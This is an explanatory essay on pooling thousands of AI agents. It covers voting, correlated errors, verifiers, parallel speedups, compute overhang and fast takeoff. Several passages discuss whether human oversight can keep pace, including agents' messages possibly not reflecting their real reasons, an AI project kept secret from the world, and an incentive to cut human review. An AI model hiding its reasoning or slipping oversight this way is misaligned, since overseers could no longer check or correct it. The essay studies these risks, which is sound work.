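# Pooling many AI systems: how fast collective capability could grow, and whether human oversight could keep up

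## What it means to pool machine intelligence

In September 2026, roughly 10,000 AI agents, all running on an unreleased OpenAI model, worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. They reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

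A company that wants more capable AI can train a better system, or it can pool many systems, which means running them at once and combining their work on shared problems. Pooling raises two questions. How much more can a group of AI systems do than its members can do alone, and could that advantage grow very quickly? Can the people, tools and laws that supervise AI keep up with such groups?

### Basic terms

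A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and which a computer uses to turn input text into output text. A company can load the same weights onto many machines, and each running process is a copy, or instance, of the model. Models handle text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so the 130 billion tokens that the Navier–Stokes agents generated come to nearly 100 billion words. Inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, limits how many copies can work at the same time.

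A copy becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal, tools and the ability to act over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines agents similarly, as systems that plan, reason and use tools to complete real tasks, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. A swarm is a large group of agents that work in parallel and can exchange messages, and its collective capability is whatever the group can do together.

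A verifier is anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a test suite for software, a human expert, or a proof checker like Lean, which confirms each step of a formal proof. Ten thousand candidate answers help little if no one can pick out the correct one. In the Navier–Stokes case, translating the proof into Lean and checking it took 17 hours on top of the 88.

### Why software pools differently from people

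An operator with spare computers can start or stop copies of an AI model in seconds, and the copies all start with the same knowledge, whereas a firm that wants a hundred more engineers has to recruit, train and retain them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed advantages of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises his list as saying that digital minds could be duplicated at will, could have well-aligned goals because they are duplicates, and could in some cases share memories. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of one program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each copy knows whatever any copy learned in the previous hour.

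Bostrom's condition was that the copies must store what they know in a common format. Present language models meet it only in part. Copies can read each other's messages, files and logs because these are all text. But a running copy does not normally change its own weights, so the others can learn of its discovery only by reading about it, which uses tokens and takes time. The developer can avoid this by training a new version and switching the agents over to it, as OpenAI did midway through the Navier–Stokes effort. An employer cannot update a staff of 10,000 people this way. However, copies that start with the same knowledge also start with the same gaps, so a thousand of them can all make the same mistake.

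The number of AI copies that can be run has been growing much faster than any human workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies two trends to estimate this growth. Inference compute was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow an "AI population" to grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows less than 5% a year. This estimate counts workers at a fixed level of skill and doesn't measure how much each additional worker contributes when thousands are already on the same problem.

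### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom used "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains, and divided it into three kinds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way a human is smarter than a chimpanzee.

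Bostrom set a high bar for collective superintelligence. A 50% rise in the world's population would fall far short of it. His example is a planet with Earth's technology and a million times as many people, where 700,000 scientists of Newton's or Einstein's calibre would be alive at once. He thought that if the members of such a collective became integrated tightly enough, they might merge into a single mind and become a quality superintelligence.

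What each kind can do directly depends on the task. Collectives are good at work that divides into parts which different members can do in parallel and check separately. They are poor at problems whose parts all depend on one another, and Bostrom suspected that one sufficiently good mind could solve some problems that no number of ordinary minds could. *Superintelligence 5* is even more skeptical of collectives. Its notes point out that a group has to divide the task and spend effort on communication between the parts, and can never produce a single worker as quick as a comparable fast mind. On this view, an equally powerful speed superintelligence can do at least as well as a collective at any task the collective can do. Groups seem to have an advantage in bringing together people with different knowledge, but the notes answer that one fast system could also try different approaches in turn.

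Bostrom also held that any of the three kinds could, given time, develop the technology to build the other two, so their "indirect reach" is equal. This claim is weaker than it first appears, because by his account humans today have the same indirect reach, provided they manage to build a superintelligence some day. His more consequential claim is that any one kind of superintelligence could produce the others sooner than people could produce the first. If so, better models and bigger groups are not rival routes to more capable AI, because a large enough group could work on designing a better model.

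### Three forms of pooling

The simplest pool consists of copies of one model. A single company holds the weights, pays for the computers and can log every message. The Navier–Stokes group was a pool of this kind, though its autonomous agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

In a designed team, someone assigns the agents different roles in advance. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of planners, executors, critics and experts that share a goal but have opposing incentives. The team is modeled on an ordinary company, where one department checks another. The agents write code that processes the raw data on a separate system and returns only a relevant summary, which limits how much each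 agent has to read.

Open networks have no common designer. Their agents have different owners and deal with one another much as firms do in a market. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) describes how ordinary software could come to work this way. Today a user's agent typically chooses and operates its tools itself, and it needs a highly capable model to do this well. If each software provider supplied an agent to run its own tools, the user's agent would have less to do and could use a weaker model. The paper argues that this would improve safety because misaligned behaviour is more likely in highly capable models. However, the records of any one job would then be scattered among several companies. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that general intelligence might first appear in such a network, as a patchwork of narrower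 agents.

Real systems mix these forms. Copies of a single model can play different roles, and a designed team can buy in agents from outside. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) places AI groups on a spectrum of cohesion from flat teams to whole ecosystems, in which some clusters of agents pursue improbable hypotheses while others act as cautious verifiers. The number of owners matters greatly for oversight, because a company can switch off its own swarm but no one can switch off an open network.

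### Takeoff and oversight

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a discontinuous one involves a jump well above the earlier trend. A takeoff can be either one without the other. If capability doubles every month along a steady curve, the takeoff is fast but not discontinuous. A sudden leap worth ten years of ordinary progress is discontinuous even if decades of slow gains follow it. Usage varies between writers, and Bostrom used "fast" only for takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days, calling those that last months or years moderate.

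Oversight is people's ability to see what AI systems do, understand it, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes similar distinctions, with separate principles for auditability, legibility, human oversight and interruptibility, and another for the stability of multi-agent systems.

Seeing what the agents did requires a record and a person or system to review it. The Navier–Stokes agents averaged about 500 messages a minute, too many for anyone to follow live. Understanding what they did is harder, though pooling may help. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* argues that a team of agents is less opaque than a single model, because the transcript of the agents' debate explains the result, while a single model offers only a trace of its weights. This is plausible for five agents debating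 a diagnosis but much less so for millions of messages, and in either case the transcript explains the result only if the messages reflect the agents' real reasons.

Judging means deciding whether the work is correct and the conduct acceptable. A verifier can settle only what it was built to check. Lean, for example, can certify that a proof is valid, but it cannot show whether an agent broke a rule while looking for it. Stopping in time depends on how fast people and institutions decide, and they do not speed up along with the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a century of technological change compressed into ten years, a pace at which the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Living through that decade would be like living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

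### From Good to the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The idea that machines might improve machines is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a remark that *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places near the start of a timeline of such arguments. The statistician I. J. Good described how machines might do this. Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then working up, at greater expense, to that of a baby and then of a baby Newton. The builders would then teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good predicted that an "explosive development in science" would follow.

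Three years later Good gave the process its lasting name, "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces his argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) even claimed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. The argument doesn't specify how fast the explosion would go, or whether one machine or many would produce it.

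The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated both points on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, along with a summary by Kaj Sotala. They agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, but disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

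Yudkowsky expected a quick, local rise on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", a phrase *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes from the debate. His reason was feedback, which works like compound interest. If someone spends the interest on a bond, they gain the same amount each year and the total grows linearly. If they reinvest it, growth is proportional to what is already there, dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially. An AI that improves its own design reinvests in this sense, whereas human researchers have never been able to redesign their own brains.

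In Hanson's view, progress came from thousands of small innovations that spread through an economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with the example of gears leading to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart led a skilled team that built computer tools meant to help it build better tools, but the team never pulled far ahead of anyone. Yudkowsky replied that this feedback loop had been too weak. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making the tool 50% better improves the team's performance by only 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement.

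Yudkowsky and Hanson also differed over how much warning there would be. Yudkowsky allowed that the rise might take two years, and Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret that long.

A company's swarm has many members who divide the work and build on each other's results, as in Hanson's economy, but one owner controls them all and need not share what they find, which is closer to Yudkowsky's local project. Yudkowsky and Hanson already disagreed in 2008 about how much such a group can gain from size. Yudkowsky held that minds combine badly when they can only talk, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees together are not as intelligent as one human. Hanson drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same two species, arguing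 that humans stood apart because they could save and accumulate knowledge that had previously died with each individual.

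## The mathematics of combining many answers and attempts

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the value of group size mostly by analogy. Part of the question has exact answers, which depend on how a group combines its members' work. The group can vote on an answer, try a problem many times and keep a successful attempt, or divide a job into parts.

### Voting

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the theorem's two assumptions. The first is that every member has the same probability p of being right, with p above one half. The second is that the members are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability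 that the majority is right rises with the number of members (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three members is right about 65% of the time, among 11 about 75% and among 101 about 98%. Larger groups do better because new voters correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose two voters join a group whose existing members are split by a single vote. The existing majority is wrong with probability 0.4, and the new voters overturn it only if both are right, so they correct the result with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. They make a correct result wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. If members are right less than half the time, adding voters makes the group less accurate. With members who are right 40% of the time, a majority vote among 11 is right about 25% of the time and among 101 only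 about 2%.

Unequal skill can also make majority voting less accurate. If two voters who are right 60% of the time join one who is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 74% of the time. An operator with one strong model can therefore lose accuracy by giving weaker models an equal vote.

When a question has many possible answers, a group can choose correctly with less accurate members, because the most common answer can win without a majority. If 30% of the answers are correct and no single wrong answer gets more than 10%, a large group will choose correctly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 500 competition mathematics problems that a small language model had answered 256 times each. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct on 45%.

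### Correlated errors

Condorcet's independence assumption fails for most groups, and especially for copies of one AI model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common causes, such as the same evidence or the same way of thinking, can make voters' errors coincide even if the voters never talk to each other. Copies of a model share their training, and often their instructions and documents.

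Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the members' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong on the same questions. The effective number of members, meaning how many fully independent ones the group is worth, is then

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers. In the derivation, each member scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If members are right with probability s, each score has variance s(1 − s), and the average of n independent scores has variance s(1 − s)/n. Correlation adds a covariance of ρs(1 − s) to the variance of the summed scores for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of members. The variance of the average becomes s(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, the same as for n_eff independent members.

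With a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between copies, 10 copies are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, 100 copies to 4.8, and 10,000 copies to about 5. The limit is 1/ρ, which is 5 here, and four copies are enough to reach half of it.

The effective number describes how precise the group's average is, so the accuracy of a majority vote has to be calculated separately. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) does this for three voters, in a model where each question has its own chance of a correct answer. If the voters are right 60% of the time on average, the majority's accuracy falls steadily from 64.8% for independent voters to 60% for identical ones. At ρ = 0.2 it is about 62.6%, and even an unlimited number of voters would reach only about 67%, because a very large group gets a question right only if its members are more likely than not to get it right.

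The word "correlation" can mislead when applied to copies of one model. If an operator asks the same model the same question a thousand times, the runs don't influence one another, and Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between runs on a given problem (about 0.0007). But the runs share the same set of likely answers. A larger vote identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, so on problems where that answer is wrong, adding answers makes the vote more likely to be wrong. On the 500 mathematics problems, voting stopped improving after about 64 answers.

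The large correlations appear across many questions, because a question that is hard for one copy is hard for all of them. They were between 0.4 and 0.6 on two sets of mathematics problems. At that level, 10,000 answers to one problem give only as much information about the model's average score as about two independent answers.

The ceiling would rise if ρ fell as the group grew. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes this with the formula ρ = cN^(−β), where N is the number of agents. If c = 0.2 and β = 0, the correlation stays at 0.2 and a group of 10,000 agents is worth 5 independent ones. The same group is worth about 480 if β = 0.5, and about 8,300 if β = 1. For ρ to fall like this, new agents have to contribute something the existing ones lack, and another copy with the same instructions does not.

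Discussion tends to raise ρ. In the same authors' model, each round of discussion removes a fixed share of the remaining disagreement. Agents that start at ρ = 0.2 and lose 30% of their disagreement per round reach about 0.73 after three rounds, and the ceiling drops from 5 to 1.4. This need not make the group less accurate, because some agents are correcting mistakes when they change their answers. But agreement is much weaker evidence after discussion than before it.

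### What diversity can repair

The natural remedy is to combine members that make different mistakes. The best-known argument for this is Hong and Page's (2004) *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation, problem solvers search for the highest value among 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random value. Each solver is a simple algorithm with three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It tries them in order, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. A group of ten solvers chosen at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better than a group of the ten with the best individual scores.

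The usual explanation is that the best solvers resemble one another and get stuck in the same places, while members of a random team do so in different places, so one can often continue where another stopped. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* adds that this requires a large pool of possible search methods and a landscape that is rugged enough, with many separate peaks.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson considers trivial in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. It assumes that every solver sometimes fails alone, that some solver can improve on any point short of the best, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. The full set of solvers must then always succeed, while a team of copies of the best solver sometimes fails, so the assumptions already contain the conclusion. Thompson also reran the simulation with teams chosen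 to be as diverse as possible, and they did worse than the median random team. This suggests that the random teams did well because of randomness rather than diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, calls the mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant but accepts that the point about randomness is valuable.

Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that the simulation's result also depends on how random the landscape is. On smoother landscapes, where nearby points have similar values, teams of the best performers do better. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from a replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

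Thompson objects that the theorem applies only to an employer who can make many clones of each job applicant. That is absurd for people, but AI companies routinely copy their models, so the objection is weaker for AI. Thompson also remarks that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times. Copies of a language model can do better, because random sampling makes their attempts vary and an operator can assign each copy a different wall.

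Combining different models can correct mistakes that only one of them makes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared two ways of choosing among candidate answers on seven benchmarks: agreement between models of different families, and repeated voting by a single model. The mixed group scored 2.6 to 20 percentage points higher on four benchmarks and about the same on the other three, where scores were mostly already close to the maximum. But models from different companies learn from similar text and make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven companies were worth only about two independent votes. Mixing models also can't help when all of them have read the same misleading document or when none of them can answer the question.

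### Repeated attempts

An operator who can recognise a success doesn't need a majority, because one correct attempt is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000, and more than 99.99% in 10,000. A group that voted would almost never choose an answer that its members reach once in a thousand tries.

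Researchers call the share of problems with at least one correct attempt "coverage". *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured it with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. On a set of real software bugs, another model solved 15.9% in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best system of the time, which was stronger than that model, solved 43% in a single attempt, fewer than the weaker model solved in 250.

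The formula applies to one problem at a time, and putting an average success rate into it exaggerates the gain. If Gemma-2B had had a 0.02% chance on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. They actually solved 7.1%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a similar example. A model that solves mathematics problems 27% of the time on average would solve 96% of them within ten tries if they were all equally hard. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never succeeded on 44 of the 128 problems.

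This spread in difficulty also slows later progress. If all problems are equally hard, a fixed number of extra attempts halves the unsolved share each time. If difficulty varies widely, the unsolved share can instead shrink as k^(−α), where k is the number of attempts, as Bay and Yearick derive. With α = 0.5, each halving of the unsolved share requires quadrupling the total number of attempts.

If p is zero, repeated attempts don't help. Brown and colleagues also tested eight models from an older family, Pythia, on the competitive programming problems, and none solved any of them in 10,000 attempts. They suspected that these models had seen too little code in training. A language model usually gives even unlikely text some tiny probability, so p may not be exactly zero, but repetition still helps little in practice. If p is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing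 at least one success.

The formula assumes that every attempt starts from scratch with the same p. A better model raises p, and agents can also raise it by building on each other's partial results. The Navier–Stokes effort had both advantages, so its success was not simply the result of 10,000 separate tries.

### The verifier

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats finding a good candidate and recognising it as separate problems, and more sampling helps only with finding it. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts on a set of mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Without a verifier, they chose answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, and the better method's success rate rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

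Most verifiers also make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, such as a faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests. Iyengar derives the effect exactly. Let t be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system submits a random accepted answer, N attempts lead to a correct submission with probability

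(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but do not change a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct, so the result cannot exceed a/s. The table applies the formula to a problem with p = 0.001 and a verifier that accepts every correct answer.

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Success with 1,000 attempts | Success with 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
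| None | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 9% |

When only one attempt in a thousand is correct, a test that catches 99% of wrong answers still accepts about ten wrong answers for every correct one. The rarer the correct answers, the stricter the verifier must be, so pooling needs the best verifiers on the hard problems where it could help most. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) likewise finds that the more attempts a model needs before one passes, the more likely that pass is false.

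Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models wrote more programs that passed basic tests but failed thorough ones. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by a strong model, even with unlimited tries. When the researchers penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They treat proof checkers as an exception, because a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct.

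Adding more AI judges is a poor substitute for a strict verifier, since judges also make correlated errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote repeats such mistakes, and it even lowers the ceiling if it raises the ratio of false acceptances to true ones.

On long jobs, checking each step can take far fewer attempts than checking only the finished product. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right half the time. If the verifier can check only the finished product, about one complete attempt in a million succeeds. If it can check every step, the agent can retry each one until it is right, which takes two tries per step on average, or about 40 in all. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* warns that a verifier for finished work does not automatically help with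 individual steps, because it may have no way to compare half-finished candidates.

### Dividing the work

A group can also finish a job sooner by sharing it out. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, limits the gain. If a fraction F of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to happen in sequence, N workers finish the job faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − F) + F/N).

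With F = 0.95, ten agents are 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 are 16.8 times as fast, and 1,000 are 19.6 times as fast. The speedup can never exceed 20 times, because the serial 5% still takes as long as before. If half the work is serial, the limit is a factor of two. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the law on teams of one to five agents with 20 programming subtasks. Teams gained most when 18 of the subtasks were independent and almost nothing when 16 depended on one another. Amdahl's formula gave an upper bound on the gains.

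The serial part may be an experiment that takes a week, or a person's approval. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, five of which are human review. A thousand agents would reduce the other 95 hours to about six minutes, so nearly all of the remaining time would be review. The operator could then go much faster only by speeding up or cutting the review, so larger groups create a growing incentive to weaken oversight.

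Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. If the parallel part grows with the number of workers while the serial part stays fixed, 100 agents that spend 5% of their time on serial work do about 95 times as much work as one agent would in the same time. Amdahl's formula applies to finishing a single project quickly, and Gustafson's to working through a long list of projects.

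Neither formula accounts for losses from coordination. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 45 for ten agents, 4,950 for 100 and about 50 million for 10,000. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) therefore adds an efficiency term E to Amdahl's law and replaces N with N × E. At E = 0.5, 100 agents count as 50, and with F = 0.95 the speed-up falls from 16.8 to 14.5. That loss is modest, but E may shrink as the group grows. If E halves whenever the group doubles, N × E stays constant and extra agents add no speed. If E falls faster than that, extra agents slow the work down, as in Frederick Brooks's remark that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Growth models of research represent such losses with a single exponent, λ.

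Groups can avoid most of these links. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, far fewer than the 50 million needed for each pair to exchange one. A coordinator who hands out tasks needs only one link to each worker, though Mieczkowski and colleagues note that one slow worker can then hold up the whole team.

### Which tasks should gain most

Pooling should help most with jobs that can be split into parts for agents to do separately, if a strict verifier can check each part with little compute. Formal mathematics fits well because agents can work on different lemmas (smaller results that a proof relies on) and Lean can check each one. Software with thorough tests comes close, as long as the tests rarely pass incorrect code.

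Some jobs are easy to check but hard to split, such as a long derivation in which each step depends on the one before. A large group can make many attempts at the whole derivation, which raises the chance of success, but it can't finish sooner than a single successful attempt would. Other jobs, such as summarising 10,000 reports, can be split among 10,000 agents and finished quickly, but the results are hard to check. If the model misreads a certain kind of table, it will do so in every report that contains one, and a vote among its copies won't reveal the error.

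Pooling should help least when the parts of a problem depend on one another and nobody can demonstrate the right answer, as in much of business strategy or foreign policy. *The more the merrier?*, a study of human decision-making, likewise found that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate. Voting can still remove random errors on such problems, but correlation between the systems' errors limits how much it helps.

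Judgements about whether a swarm of agents behaved acceptably are often hard to check. An operator may get much more done by doubling the number of agents on a checkable problem, but doubling the number of similar AI reviewers adds little independent judgement.

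## How suddenly pooled capability could appear

New copies of an AI system start in seconds, so a pool can grow much faster than its members improve. Capability could also rise suddenly if someone connects agents that already exist. Neither kind of jump requires AI systems to do AI research, which would add a separate feedback loop.

### Copies from the training hardware

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so when a developer finishes training, the same machines can run a very large number of copies on the first day. Researchers call this a compute overhang, because the hardware to run many powerful systems exists before the software does.

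Two rules of thumb give its size. Let N be the number of parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights) and D the number of tokens in the training data. To produce one token, a computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training on one token takes about three times as many, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. The whole training run takes about 6ND operations, so a cluster that finishes in T seconds performs 6ND/T operations a second. Dividing by 2N gives the number of tokens it can generate each second:

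(6ND/T) / 2N = 3D/T.

A cluster that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) could then generate about 10 million tokens a second, enough to run about 260,000 copies at 40 tokens a second each. The Navier–Stokes agents averaged about 41 tokens a second, so the cluster could run about 25 efforts of that size at once.

The number of copies a training cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs a proportionally larger cluster to train it in the same time. More training data does raise the number. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post that compares such estimates, describes how the researcher Tom Davidson arrived at 300,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4. Davidson expected ten times as many copies with each new generation, assuming each would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

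### Corrections to the estimate

Chips usually work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train it, but the formula assumes equal efficiency. To produce each token, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, along with a record of everything the copy has read and written so far. Operators run many copies side by side so that one fetch of the weights serves them all, but each copy has its own record, which grows as the copy works. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a 2025 estimate by a research group that tracks AI trends, assumes that inference uses only 5% to 30% of the chips' peak speed. If a cluster reaches 40% of peak speed in training and 10% in inference, it can run 65,000 copies instead of 260,000.

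Limits on computing power affect long jobs most. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text one large open model could generate on all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the model could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is common when agents work for hours, it could generate only 500 million a second.

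Many current models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. Sparsity reduces the compute needed for both training and running a model, so the formula still holds if N counts only the parameters in use. Using the wrong count leads to large errors. *Counting AGIs* estimates about 52,000 copies of GPT-4 if the model uses all its parameters for each token, and 518,000 if it uses a tenth of them.

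Reinforcement learning could raise or lower the estimate. In this training, a model attempts a task many times and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. This takes computation on top of the 6ND, so finishing within the same 100 days requires a larger cluster, which can then run more copies. But reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length before they answer. If a model needs 100 times as much computation per task, the cluster can handle only 1% as many tasks on release day, according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The first human-level systems might then cost more to run than people earn, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they spread.

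A developer can recover some of the lost copies by training a new model to imitate the answers that an old one reached through long reasoning. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, by training its network to predict the moves that the same network chose after an extensive search. When both played without search, the retrained network was better than its predecessor. If a developer did the same with the results of a large swarm, a capability that had needed thousands of agents could take little compute to copy.

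Developers also own more machines than they use for one training run, which makes the formula's result too low. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used around 44% of them to run models. However, customers were already using much of that capacity, and a developer may want the training cluster for its next model. Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, while users' demand for tokens grows about tenfold. A developer that wants to run a very large swarm may therefore have to turn away paying customers.

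### From copies to workers

A copy that generates 40 tokens a second may do more or less work than one person. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day, and converted this into human workers in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

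The same conversions give anything from 110,000 to 3.7 million workers for the 260,000 copies on the example cluster. A personal blog post, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), estimates 6.8 million "AI workers" for the whole world, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone. Both estimates imply a little under 3 million tokens per worker per working day, so they differ mainly over how much text the available hardware can generate.

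| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | Copies on one training cluster, at 40 tokens a second | 260,000 |
| Davidson | Copies of GPT-4 on its training cluster, at 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Human-equivalent workers on OpenAI's inference hardware | 7 million |
| 01.me, 2026 | Agents worldwide at 100 tokens a second, 40 hours a week | 6.8 million |
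| Epoch AI, 2026 | Copies on the world's Blackwell chips, at 40 tokens a second | 12.5 million to 500 million |

The number of AI copies could matter even if AI stopped improving. *Counting AGIs* considers a "coldsnap", in which AI reaches human level and then stalls, for example because governments pause development or a war cuts off the supply of chips. The number of copies would then determine how much the world changed. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling the US workforce.

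### When more copies make a jump

The day before a new model comes out, its developer can usually run a similar number of copies of the previous one. The release changes the ability of each copy, so having many copies does not by itself cause a sudden jump in collective capability. But if a strict verifier is available, pooling can turn a barely visible improvement in each copy into a large one for the group.

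If a new model raises the chance of success per attempt from one in a million to one in a thousand, a group that makes 10,000 independent attempts goes from almost certainly failing to almost certainly succeeding. Yet someone who tests the old and new models 100 times each will probably see no successes from either. Across many problems of varying difficulty, the gain would be more gradual, so a jump is most likely on a single goal that someone values enough to pay for thousands of attempts.

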